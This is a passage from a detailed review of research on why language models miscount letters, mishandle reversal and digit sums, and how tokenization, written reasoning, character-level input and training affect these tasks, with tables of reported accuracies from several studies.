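Commercial models differ from these idealised networks in training, design and numerical precision. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) conclude that no theoretical result predicts or forbids counting at any length in such models, and that researchers must measure how far each one can count.

### Why written steps change the problem

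When a model writes out its working, it no longer has to fit the whole procedure into one forward pass. Suppose it has spelled "strawberry" and now writes a running count of r's beside each letter:

s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3

When a model counts the r's in a word by writing out a running total, each step needs only the previous total and the next letter. The model adds one if the letter is an r. Because it writes each total into the text, its layers don't have to compute a precise proportion and convert it into a count. For the digit sum of 4827193, the running totals are 4, 12, 14, 21, 22, 31 and 34.

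To reverse 4827193, the model can first write it with spaces, as 4 8 2 7 1 9 3, which usually gives each digit its own token, and then copy the digits from the end. Even if the model skips this step, it can spread some of the computation over several forward passes, because the answer takes several tokens. Writing 391 | 728 | 4 takes three forward passes, whereas a bare count such as "3" takes only one.

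The model still has to recall the spelling, but writing it down separates that step from the counting.

Theory supports the idea that written steps add computing power. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. With written steps, a transformer can imitate a step-by-step machine by writing the machine's state and memory into its output. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little, while a number proportional to the length itself is enough to imitate any finite-state machine, such as the one that checks parity. Writing one line per letter makes the number of steps proportional to the length.

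But counting, reversal and digit sums are all in TC⁰, so the limits of that class give no reason to think that these tasks require written steps. The steps help in practice because the network can reuse one simple operation it has practised often, instead of learning a special circuit that handles the whole string at once.

Each step is another chance to make a mistake, so even a small error rate per step adds up over a long input.

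Written notes also help only if the model can match them to the right place in the input. Dai and Fan argue that chain of thought can carry a value forward when the model can name that value and find it again in the text, but that a position in a row of identical items has nothing to identify it. In 4827193 every digit is different, so a model that has just copied the 7 can tell that the 1 comes next. In 7777777, the digit it has just copied doesn't show how far along the string it is. The same problem arises on a small scale in the "rr" of "strawberry", where the model has to keep track of whether it has copied one r or both.

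## Do the errors follow the way words and numbers are cut into tokens?

If models miscount letters because tokens hide them, they should make more errors on words whose tokens hide more letters. Researchers can test this without altering the input by asking a model thousands of questions, recording how its tokenizer splits each word, and looking for properties that correlate with wrong answers. Several teams have done this and reached conflicting conclusions.

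Much of the conflict comes from a simple identity:

letters in the word = number of tokens × average letters per token

If two words have the same length, the one with more tokens has fewer letters hidden inside each token. If the words differ in length, the one with more tokens is usually longer, so the model has more letters to count. A study that doesn't hold length fixed mixes these two effects.

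### Counting letters and locating them

Uzan and Pinter built CharBench from 175,000 strings of four to ten characters, balanced by length. They asked seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, four kinds of question. They told the models to reply with only the final number, so the models could not spell the word out first. Positions in the table start from 0.

| Task | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
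|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | s in "mississippi" → 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" → 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position | e in "cheese" → 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position | n in "cinnamon" → 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The strawberry question is therefore the easiest of the four. Guessing may explain part of the gap, because letter counts are usually small numbers, while a letter's last position in a ten-letter word could be any of ten. But locating a letter also requires information that counting doesn't, namely the order of the letters inside its token and the length of every token before it. Reversing a word depends on this positional information too, so a good score on letter counting is little evidence that a model can do it.

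Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of each word. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative one means accuracy falls as the property increases.

| Property | Letter counting, average | Letter counting, GPT-4o | Last position, average | Last position, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | −0.209 | −0.099 | −0.185 | −0.180 |
| Correct answer | −0.307 | −0.340 | 0.071 | −0.126 |
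| Number of tokens | −0.048 | 0.009 | −0.039 | 0.020 |
| Average characters per token | −0.136 | −0.083 | −0.134 | −0.185 |
| Length of the token with the letter | – | – | −0.148 | −0.259 |

Models made more counting errors when the letter occurred more often and when the word was longer, but the number of tokens hardly mattered. The length of the token containing the letter was the best predictor of GPT-4o's position errors. In str | aw | berry, for example, GPT-4o would tend to have more trouble locating the y, in a five-letter token, than the w, in a two-letter one.

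None of these relationships is strong. A correlation of −0.259 accounts for about 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o answered correctly. Token length also barely predicted the last-position errors of GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. Some of the weaker models were more accurate when the letter was near the end of the word, probably because models tended to give positions that were too late, which made them more likely to be right for those letters.

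Uzan and Pinter conclude that neither the number of tokens nor their average length is a dominant factor in accuracy. However, they calculated each correlation separately, so the near-zero correlation for the number of tokens could result from two effects cancelling out. Splitting a word of a given length into more tokens makes the tokens shorter, which should help, but words with more tokens also tend to have more letters, which hurts.

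### Which words models miscount

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on how many times each letter appears in each of 10,000 words. One wrong count made the whole word an error. The best model, GPT-4o, got 17% of the words wrong, and most of the others got more than half wrong.

The next table shows how each property correlated with errors, as a range across the eight models. A positive number means that errors became more common as the property increased.

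| Property of the word | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|
| Frequency in a large collection of text | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of letters minus number of different letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

The last row measures repetition. "Strawberry" has ten letters but only eight different ones, so it scores two. Repetition was the factor most strongly related to errors in every model. Word frequency had almost no relationship with errors, so the models do not seem to have relied on memorised facts about common words.

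The scoring method inflates the correlation with length, because a longer word usually has more distinct letters, and each is another chance to fail. Fu and colleagues' results for individual letters avoid this problem. Models were usually right about letters that occurred once, but their error rates rose sharply for letters that occurred more often. When a letter occurred two or three times, most wrong answers were too low.

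Fu and colleagues also tested tokenization more directly, using letters that occur exactly twice in a word. The two copies can be in the same token, like the r's in "berry", or in different tokens, like the l's in "unbelievable", which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into un | bel | ievable. Error rates were similar in both cases, so Fu and colleagues concluded that the main problem is counting, not tokenization.

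This conclusion is only partly justified, because the input hides the letters in both cases. The comparison shows that where the token boundary falls matters little, but it is weaker evidence about whether hiding the letters matters. The result for letters in different tokens is more informative. Models seldom listed letters that were absent from a word and usually noticed letters that occurred once, so they could probably tell that "bel" and "ievable" each contain an l but failed to add the two counts.

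Fu and colleagues mention another possibility, that models favour small answers because most letters in a word occur once or not at all. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found an extreme case. On a letter-counting test where random answers would score 33%, versions of Gemma and Qwen nearly always gave the same number, typically one, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. A model that answers "one" regardless of the word will make more errors on words with repeated letters, however the tokenizer splits them. The link between repeated letters and errors is therefore weak evidence that the errors come from mistakes made while counting.

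### Why random strings can be easier than words

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random strings of the same length. It tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, some both with and without a reasoning mode. The random strings averaged 1.89 characters per token, compared with 3.17 for the English words. Models should do better on the words if familiarity helps, and better on the random strings if long tokens hurt.

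Of 197 comparisons between English words and random strings, 25 showed a statistically significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. When asked for the length of a string, for instance, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was right for 79% of English words and 97% of random strings. The other 172 showed no significant difference, often because models scored nearly perfectly on both.

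The comparison holds length constant, so it supports the idea that long tokens cause errors. But random strings may also be easier because they don't trigger the bias towards real words that Edman and colleagues found.

Larni and colleagues also sorted the questions about length by the number of tokens in the word. Without reasoning, accuracy on English fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. They treat this as further evidence that tokenization causes the errors.

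More tokens were therefore associated with higher accuracy in the comparison with random strings but lower accuracy in the comparison between English words. The second comparison doesn't hold length fixed. At 3.17 characters per token, a six-token word has about 19 letters, so it is harder than a one-token word such as "getter" whether or not tokenization hides letters from the model. It also requires more steps, since a model that has stored the length of each token must retrieve one number for "getter" but retrieve and add six for the longer word.

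Random strings were easier than English words with the same number of tokens, but this comparison doesn't hold length fixed either. At the average number of letters per token, a three-token English word has nine or ten letters, while a three-token random string has five or six. The random strings may have been easier because they were shorter, not because of how they were split into tokens.

Larni and colleagues add that when a model's answer was off by one, the word nearly always contained a token of several letters. Gemma 4, for example, gave 11 as the length of "undeclared", which has ten letters and is split into unde | cl | ared. But nearly all English words contain such tokens, including the words whose length the models got right.

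A better method is partial correlation, which measures the relationship between two quantities while holding a third fixed. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied it to models' performance on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the New York Times. Each puzzle requires finding words using only seven given letters, one of which is compulsory. Within a family of models, the number of tokens had no further relationship with performance once Tuck and Verma controlled for word length. But Spelling Bee involves searching for words, so the result may not carry over to counting letters in a word that the question supplies.

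### SyntaxBench's other tasks

Most of the larger models did well at detecting whether a string contained a given letter. Results varied more for edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. With four worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 89%, and no other model scored above 43%.

The hardest task gave the models a text of 200 to 500 words and asked them to copy out the characters between two numbered positions. GPT-OSS-20B scored highest, at 6.75% with four examples, and the other models scored between 0% and 0.5%. The English texts averaged 2,128 characters, so a model had to keep track of its position across far more characters than in any question about a single word. Two lines of code could do this, and Larni and colleagues recommend using software for such tasks.

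A task closely related to string reversal is classifying strings as palindromes, which equal their own reversal, or non-palindromes. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without its reasoning mode and 88.6% with it, mainly because it recognised fewer of the real palindromes (77.25%, down from 90.75%). With no examples, however, reasoning raised its overall accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. Gemma 4 performed about equally well in both modes. Larni and colleagues suggest that written reasoning interferes with tasks a model can already do, but they did not test this explanation, and Qwen's opposite results under the two prompts show that the effect depends on more than the task.

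### Tests of three popular explanations

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested three common explanations for counting errors. They asked nine models questions about 500 English words. GPT-4o counted how often a letter occurred correctly in 82.4% of cases, and the open models did so in 27.2% to 60.8%. Letter-counting scores did not correspond to mathematics scores. Microsoft's Phi-3 solved 82.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but answered 39% of the letter-counting questions correctly.

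Xu and Ma separated the letters with dashes, spaces or commas, and also forced the tokenizer to give each letter its own token. Neither change noticeably improved performance, so they rejected tokenization as the explanation for the errors. But the model is also less familiar with such input, which could cancel out the benefit of seeing individual letters. Other experiments that change the tokens have had different results. In EXECUTE, for example, splitting English into bytes raised Llama 3.3's scores on every operation.

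To test whether too little training on characters explains the errors, Xu and Ma used a task that models already did well, judging whether a film review was positive or negative. When they spelled the reviews out letter by letter, accuracy fell only slightly. They concluded that models can reason about characters without much training on them. However, this task requires a model to recognise words from their separate letters, while letter counting usually requires it to know which letters a word contains. A model could recognise "terrible" when it is spelled out and still not know how many r's are in the word.

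In words of eight and of twelve letters, Xu and Ma found no clear relationship between the number of different letters and the accuracy of GPT-4o or Llama 3. Yehudai and colleagues had argued that counting becomes harder as the number of different symbols grows, but the result fits the calculation that their bound places little constraint on words. When Xu and Ma fixed the number of different letters at four or eight and varied the length, accuracy fell once words reached about ten letters. But a longer word with the same number of different letters must repeat letters more often, so this test cannot separate the effect of length from that of repetition, which Fu and colleagues found so important.

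Xu and Ma also found that models with extra training in mathematics or theorem proving did not count noticeably better than general models. Neither did coding models when they answered in ordinary language, but the coding models solved the tasks perfectly when asked to write Python. They could therefore turn the question into a correct procedure, and their wrong answers came from carrying it out themselves.

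Training on one counting task did not produce a general counting ability. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on letter counting, its score on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its score on stating a word's length fell from 74.6% to 64.4%, and its score on counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. Asking for written reasoning worked better, bringing GPT-4o close to 100% on all the tasks. This suggests that GPT-4o could usually recover the spelling from its ordinary tokens when it reasoned in writing.

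### One-digit and three-digit tokens

Numbers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can compare one-digit tokens with three-digit ones. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested models of that time on 17 kinds of numerical task, with no written working. One task, equivalent to letter counting, is to count how often a digit appears in a number, such as the 2s in 27422. Another is to find the digit at a given position. GPT-4o did this well for short numbers, but for numbers of 61 to 100 digits it was right only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

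Qwen2 reads one digit per token, but it still had trouble counting the digits in long numbers. Its accuracy was almost 100% for numbers of up to ten digits, about 50% for 11 to 20 digits, and below 5% for longer ones. Tokenization cannot have hidden the digits, so the errors must have another cause, such as the difficulty of counting a long sequence in one forward pass.

To isolate the effect of token size, Yang and colleagues trained their own networks on arithmetic, using tokens of one, two or three digits. At 0.9 billion parameters, one-digit tokens gave the best results on addition and multiplication, and their advantage was larger on numbers longer than those in training. At 3 billion parameters, two-digit tokens did as well as one-digit tokens on addition, but three-digit tokens still did worse. Larger networks can therefore overcome some of the disadvantage of longer tokens.

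Three-digit tokens could cause errors when a network reads the question or when it writes the answer. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated these possibilities by training small networks to add three-digit numbers in four ways. They wrote the numbers with the last digit first, so each digit of the answer depended only on digits the network had already reached. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best saved versions of each network.

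| Tokens in the question | Tokens in the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One digit | One digit | 100% |
| Three digits | One digit | 98.6% |
| One digit | Three digits | 98.9% |
| Three digits | Three digits | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from how the answer is split into tokens. A network that writes 578 as one token has to work out all three digits in a single forward pass, and a mistake in any of them makes the whole token wrong. A network that writes one-digit tokens can work out one digit at a time. In their training runs, networks that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably however the input was split, while networks that wrote three-digit tokens did not.

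The accuracy figures support that conclusion less clearly. Among networks that wrote three-digit tokens, those that read single digits scored 98.9% and those that read three-digit tokens scored 85.3%, so the question's tokens mattered too. The two designs that read one kind of token and wrote the other also had almost the same accuracy. The evidence that the answer's tokens matter more therefore comes mainly from how reliably the networks learned.

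In digit reversal, one-digit tokens make both reading the input and writing the answer easier. For a digit sum, they make reading easier but can make writing harder. The answer 34, for example, is one token for Llama 3 but two for Qwen. Qwen has to write the 3 first, and to get it right it must already have computed that the total is in the thirties. In letter counting, the answer is usually a single digit, so only the tokens in the question matter.

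In large models, the size of number tokens makes little difference to simple sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports addition accuracies of 100% for two Llama 3 models and 99% for OLMo 2, which all use multi-digit tokens, and 98.5% for Gemma 2, which uses single-digit tokens. These scores are so close to perfect that the test could hardly have detected a disadvantage for either design, and the models also differ in their training.

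Researchers often overlook differences in how models split numbers into tokens when they compare them. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that split them differently without saying so. If Qwen beats Llama at reversing digits in such a comparison, Qwen may reason better, or it may benefit from receiving and writing the digits one at a time.

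## What changes when the model is given the characters directly?

Correlations such as those from CharBench mix the effects of tokens with those of word length and repeated letters. Researchers can avoid this by asking the same question twice and changing only the form of the input. The word, the letter and the right answer stay the same, so any difference in accuracy beyond chance must come from the change of form.

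If accuracy rises when the model is given the characters directly, the tokens were causing at least some of the errors. They may have caused some even if accuracy doesn't rise, because the new form is also less familiar to the model, which may offset any improvement.

### Putting separators between the letters

Adding separators works even with commercial models whose tokenizers researchers cannot alter. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's and asked how often one of the letters occurred. They wrote each string in four formats:

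- In a plain string, such as abbab, the tokenizer usually merges two to four letters into a token.
- With spaces or with commas between the letters, each letter has a different token but often shares it with a separator.
- With quotation marks and commas, as in "a", "b", "b", each letter is a token by itself.

The model either answered at once or wrote out its steps, following a prompt that told it to keep a running count. It had no tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the letter a, from 1,000 strings in each length range.

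| Format | 10–20 letters, at once | 10–20 letters, with steps | 30–40 letters, at once | 30–40 letters, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

On the longer strings, fully separating the letters raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and having the model write out its steps lowered it by 4.4, but doing both raised it by 49.7. A running count doesn't help if the model can't tell which letter comes next, and separating the letters helps little if the model must add up 35 of them in one forward pass. Either obstacle was enough to produce a wrong answer, so the errors can't be divided into a fixed share caused by tokenization and another caused by counting.

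The errors also became smaller. On plain strings of 30 to 40 letters, every wrong answer was too low, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model missing a's inside tokens such as "abaa". With quotation marks, most wrong answers were only one to three too low.

GPT-4o mini counted letters unreliably even when each letter had its own token. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% at about 15 letters to 56.1% at 35, whereas a constant error rate per letter would imply about 93% at 35. Strings of only a's and b's contain many runs of the same letter, and the model may lose its place in them. It did almost as well on strings of 80 to 100 letters made from four different letters, where such runs are shorter.

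Those four-letter strings also test whether accuracy depends on the letter. With quotation marks and commas, accuracy was lower for letters that are more common in English, falling from 61.6% for z to 60.2% for b, 54.1% for r and 51.9% for e. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the embeddings of common letters carry more unrelated information, which interferes with the counting. Each letter had its own token, so the difference cannot be due to letters being hidden inside longer tokens.

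Accuracy also depended on the instructions. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, a follow-up from 2025, compares the detailed prompt with one that only asked the model to think step by step. On fully separated strings of 30 to 40 letters, GPT-4o mini counted the a's correctly 34.9% of the time with the general prompt and 56.1% with the detailed one. With the general prompt, it sometimes noted whether each letter matched but didn't keep a count. That is a reasoning failure, because the model had access to the letters but used the wrong steps.

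Other models from 2024 also benefited from separators. The next table gives their accuracy at counting a's in strings of 30 to 40 letters when they wrote out their steps.

| Format | GPT-4o mini | Qwen Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 2.0 | 16.2 | 50.6 |
| Spaces | 10.9 | 31.1 | 76.1 |
| Commas | 28.1 | 59.2 | 91.4 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 56.1 | 68.1 | 87.3 |

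Claude did best with commas. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the quotation marks led it to write much longer working, in which it made mistakes.

The follow-up also reports that o1 got 50% right on plain strings of this length, while GPT-4o mini got 70.8% right when counting b's in strings with separated letters. It presents this as a small model outperforming a larger one, but because the inputs differed, the comparison is weak evidence of which model reasons better.

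These experiments probably exaggerate how hard it is for models to count letters in ordinary words. Tokens such as "abaa" rarely occur in text, so models have had little chance to learn their spelling. In Xu and Ma's tests on English words, GPT-4o counted letters almost perfectly when it wrote out its steps, even without separators between the letters.

### Sorting and reversing

The follow-up also tested GPT-4o mini on reversing and sorting characters, and the model wrote out its steps each time. It received the characters either as a plain string or as a list, such as ['c', 'a', 't']. One prompt included the instruction to think step by step, and the other gave a procedure for reversal: take the first character off the input, put it at the front of the output, and show what remains. The table gives the percentage of random letter strings that the model reversed correctly.

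| Length | General prompt, string | General prompt, list | Procedure given, string | Procedure given, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 46.0 | 70.0 | 50.2 | 72.1 |
| 15–20 | 2.5 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 44.4 |
| 25–30 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |

Each change helped on its own, unlike in counting. At 15 to 20 letters, the list added 17.6 points, the procedure added 22.4, and both together added 41.9. Some of the errors on plain strings therefore came from the format and some from a poor choice of steps.

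More than half the answers at that length were still wrong. One possible reason is that the list separates only the letters of the input. The prompts asked for the result as an ordinary string, so the model may again be writing and rereading tokens of several letters as it builds its answer.

Words were harder to reverse than random letters even when both were given as lists of letters. With the general prompt, GPT-4o mini reversed 38.1% of the random lists of 10 to 15 letters but 22.4% of the lists that spelled words. The letters were separate in both, so how the question was tokenized doesn't explain the gap, but the bias towards real words that Edman and colleagues described might explain it.

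In sorting, lists helped much more with digits than with letters. With five to ten characters and the general prompt, lists raised accuracy from 56.2% to 84.4% for digits and from 24.6% to 32.0% for letters. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* attributes this difference to the type of symbol, but the tasks also differed in difficulty. There are only ten digits, and their order is very familiar, whereas the prompt's rule for letters put capitals before lower-case letters. At 15 to 20 characters, accuracy was below 5% for both, even with lists.

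### Changing the tokens but not the text

Separators change the text as well as the tokens. With an open model, researchers can bypass the tokenizer and give the model a different sequence of tokens that spells the same text. Zheng and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, without further training. They asked it 1,001 questions about how often the most common letter occurs in a word of five to ten letters.

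With one token per character, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, so the model still made about four fifths as many errors as before. The gain is a net figure, so the new tokens may have corrected more than 7% of the answers and made some others wrong.

The remaining errors are not all failures to count, because character tokens also lower the models' performance in general. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 standard tests, most of which have nothing to do with spelling. With character tokens, Llama's performance averaged 79.4% of its usual level, compared with 90.8% for Qwen2.5, the strongest of the three, and 62.0% for OLMo 2. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score fell from 82.0% to 66.0%. If character tokens lower letter-counting scores in the same way, access to the letters helps by more than seven points. How much more is unclear, because Llama's losses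 ranged from nothing on one test to 24 points on another.

Llama's score on CUTE also fell, from 68.0% to 52.7%, which is surprising for a benchmark about characters. However, CUTE includes word tasks, on which splitting words into characters can only hurt performance. Zheng and colleagues give only the overall score, so Llama could have improved on the letter tasks, as Llama 3.3 did in EXECUTE, but lost more on the word tasks.

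Another experiment suggests why such input lowers performance. Llama correctly repeated words it received as separate characters 92.0% of the time. Zheng and colleagues then showed it two words, a misspelled one in ordinary tokens and a correct one split into characters, and asked which was misspelled. Llama chose correctly 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It could recognise the word but could not reliably tell unusual tokens from a spelling mistake. A model that mistakes its input for a misspelling may "correct" it to the familiar word and lose the benefit of the separate letters.

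Models also seem to confuse tokens with text when they write. In *Say Anything but This*, researchers asked ten open models to replace certain words in news articles, in more than 11,000 trials. Sometimes a model wrote the same word with different tokens, such as un | bel | ievable instead of a single token for "unbelievable". The researchers call these "phantom edits" and argue that the model treats the new token IDs as a real replacement.

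A simpler explanation is that the model failed to replace the word and happened to write it with different tokens. The researchers also blocked these alternative tokens and report that the models then often succeeded. But blocking ways of writing the old word pushes a model towards a new one regardless of what caused the original failure.

### Regrouping the digits

The largest gain in Zheng and colleagues' experiments came from a change that revealed no hidden symbols. When they grouped Llama 3.1's digits in threes from the right instead of the left, its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. One of the problems was 8492079913 + 4877278482:

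| Grouping | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | 849, 207, 991, 3 | 487, 727, 848, 2 |
| From the right | 8, 492, 079, 913 | 4, 877, 278, 482 |

Grouping digits from the right, as commas do in written numbers, gives each token a fixed place value. The last token counts ones, the one before it thousands, and so on. The model can add 913 and 482 to get 1,395, keep 395 and carry the 1 to the thousands. With grouping from the left, a token's value depends on how many digits follow it. In this problem, 849 stands for 8,490 million, but at the start of a nine-digit number it would stand for 849 million.

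Both groupings hide individual digits inside three-digit tokens, so the improvement must come from how the digits are grouped. A model's access to symbols therefore depends on more than whether each one has its own token. The result also complicates Baeumel and colleagues' view that the answer's tokens matter most, because Llama probably still wrote its answers in groups from the left. Zheng and colleagues found that models generally reply in their normal tokens whatever tokens they receive.

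Zheng and colleagues took the idea from *Tokenization Counts* (2024), Singh and Strouse's study of arithmetic in the leading models of the time. According to *Say Anything but This*, work of this kind shows that changing how digits are grouped shifts accuracy substantially and alters the errors models make. These results don't carry over directly to digit sums or reversal, because a digit sum is the same however the digits are grouped, and reversal moves digits to new places.

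### Teaching a model how its tokens are spelled

If unfamiliar input is part of the problem, researchers can change the training instead of the test. Sims and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter network on text in which they had randomly split tokens in two, making about one split for every ten tokens. They then trained it further on questions such as which of four words has the most n's, and did the same with an identical network that had seen only ordinary tokens. Both networks received ordinary tokens during this further training and in the test.

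The network that had seen split tokens soon answered almost perfectly, while the other never reached high accuracy. Both received the same input, with the same letters hidden, so the difference came from what they had learned about their tokens. The method also worked on a network given 30,000 steps of ordinary training and then 2,000 steps with split tokens. A network can therefore do well even when its tokenizer merges letters, at least if it is small and trained on the task.

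*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* averages each token's usual embedding, which is learned for that token alone, with the sum of its characters' embeddings, which are marked with their positions. The researchers compared a model of about 800 million parameters trained this way with one that had ordinary embeddings. Each prompt included three worked examples.

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Embeddings with spelling |
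|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse a word | 0% | 0% |

This design can help most with counting, because adding up the embeddings of a token's characters is nearly the same as counting them. When asked to reverse a word, both models wrote it forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw". The researchers conclude that reversal requires "algorithmic reasoning" as well as access to the characters.

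The result is weak evidence for that conclusion. A model that interpreted the task correctly but made mistakes in the steps would probably produce scrambled letters or a partly reversed word. Copying the word looks more like a failure to interpret the prompt. Both models were small, had no training in following instructions, and scored below 2% on GSM8K. Testing them on reversing a list of whole words would have shown whether they could follow the instruction.

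The design also changes only the input embeddings. To write "taehw", a model has to choose tokens by their spelling, which it doesn't have to do when the answer is a count. The new embeddings don't directly help with that choice. The zero could therefore reflect a missing procedure, a misread prompt or trouble writing the answer, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### Models trained on bytes

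Separate letters are never unfamiliar input for a model trained on bytes from the start. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of transformers with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. One model in each pair received ordinary tokens and the other received bytes, and both were trained on about the same amount of text. The researchers then trained all the models further, including on exercises like those in CUTE, and tested them on CUTE itself.

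The models with ordinary tokens scored between 17.3% and 31.5% at inserting letters into words, depending on size, while the byte models scored between 99.2% and 99.8%. All of the models scored above 97% at inserting words into sentences. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter pair, with detection scores adjusted so that guessing would give 0.

| Operation | Tokens: letters in words | Tokens: letters in random strings | Tokens: words in sentences | Bytes: letters in words |
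|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 78.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inserting | 31.5 | 95.1 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Deleting | 41.1 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Substituting | 32.0 | 94.8 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Swapping | 18.0 | 89.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The model with ordinary tokens had learned the operations, since it performed them well on whole words and on random strings. It failed mainly when the letters were inside the long tokens of real words. Greater size did little to make up for the lack of direct access to letters. The smallest byte model swapped letters correctly 99.5% of the time, compared with 18.0% for a token model about fifteen times as large.

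Besides receiving different input, a byte model does more computation than a token model on the same text, and Wang and colleagues also adjusted its design and training. The extra computation is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because the token models managed the same operations on random strings. A more important limit is that all the models had been trained on such exercises, so the scores show what each kind can learn, not what it would do without that training. CUTE also includes no counting or reversal. The task that Wang and colleagues call "inverse spelling" is to join spaced-out letters into a word.

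The largest token model could often spell the words that it failed to edit. It spelled 81.8% of words correctly and inserted letters correctly into 95.1% of random strings. If it could do both steps in sequence with the same reliability, it would get about 78% of insertions into words right. It got 31.5% when the prompt asked for only the final answer. Most of its errors therefore came from failing to use spellings it knew when it had to answer immediately.

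## Does the model know the letters even when it answers wrongly?

A model can spell a word correctly and still give the wrong answer to a question that depends on the spelling, as Wang and colleagues' token models often did. This could be a readout failure, if the network computed the right answer but didn't output it, or a reasoning failure, if it never computed the right answer. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the network's activations.

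### How a model learns spelling it never sees

Text rarely spells out its own words, but the embeddings that models learn from it still contain information about letters. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) used only the embeddings of two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to recover spellings, and correctly spelled up to a third of each vocabulary.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a token contained a particular letter from its embedding, the numbers that represent the token inside a model. Probes did better on larger models. Kaushal and Mahowald suggested two sources for this letter information. The first is that letters are related to meaning and grammar, as in verb forms that end in "ing". The second is that tokenizers split similar text in different ways, so a word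 may appear as one token in one place and, when misspelled, as several shorter tokens in another.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, tested explanations of this kind by training small networks on altered text. They first corrected the method by matching token lengths. A long token is more likely than a short one to contain any given letter, so a probe can score above chance by detecting length. With lengths matched, the probes were 84.0% accurate for GPT-J, a 2021 model, and 75.5% accurate for GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing. Both scores were about four points higher without matching. Sato and Sasano also found that the higher accuracies in Kaushal and Mahowald's main results applied only to the letter z.

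Sato and Sasano's own network, trained on ordinary web text, reached 66.7% accuracy. They then replaced each token in the training text with a fixed random string, so the spellings of "dreams" and "dreaming" were no longer related. Accuracy fell to 53.8%, which suggests that much of the network's knowledge of letters comes from related words with similar spellings.

In another version, Sato and Sasano replaced each letter with a random one every time it occurred. This text contained no words, but accuracy was still 58.2%. The remaining information came from the tokenizer. If its first merge joins s and t, for example, it will never split a word between an s and a t that follows it. A network that learns which tokens follow each other therefore learns something about their first and last letters. When they removed these patterns in a further experiment, by swapping tokens at random for others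 of the same length, accuracy fell to chance.

Knowledge acquired in this way is patchy. The probes were right for 80.4% of tokens of up to three letters, but only 62.3% of tokens of seven or more. Researchers disagree about whether teaching spelling explicitly makes a better language model. Itzhak and Levy found that it made almost no difference to how fast their models learned, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, which builds the characters into every embedding, reports consistent gains on standard tests, most of them unrelated to spelling.

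### Why the ability appears late in training

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) tracked learning in networks trained on 19 artificial tasks, 7 with whole words and 12 with characters. The character tasks included removing every r from a sentence and reversing each word, but not counting. A sentence contained 16 words, each a random string encoded as a single token. If an operation changed a word, the result appeared as separate letters, so the networks could learn spellings only indirectly, from many examples.

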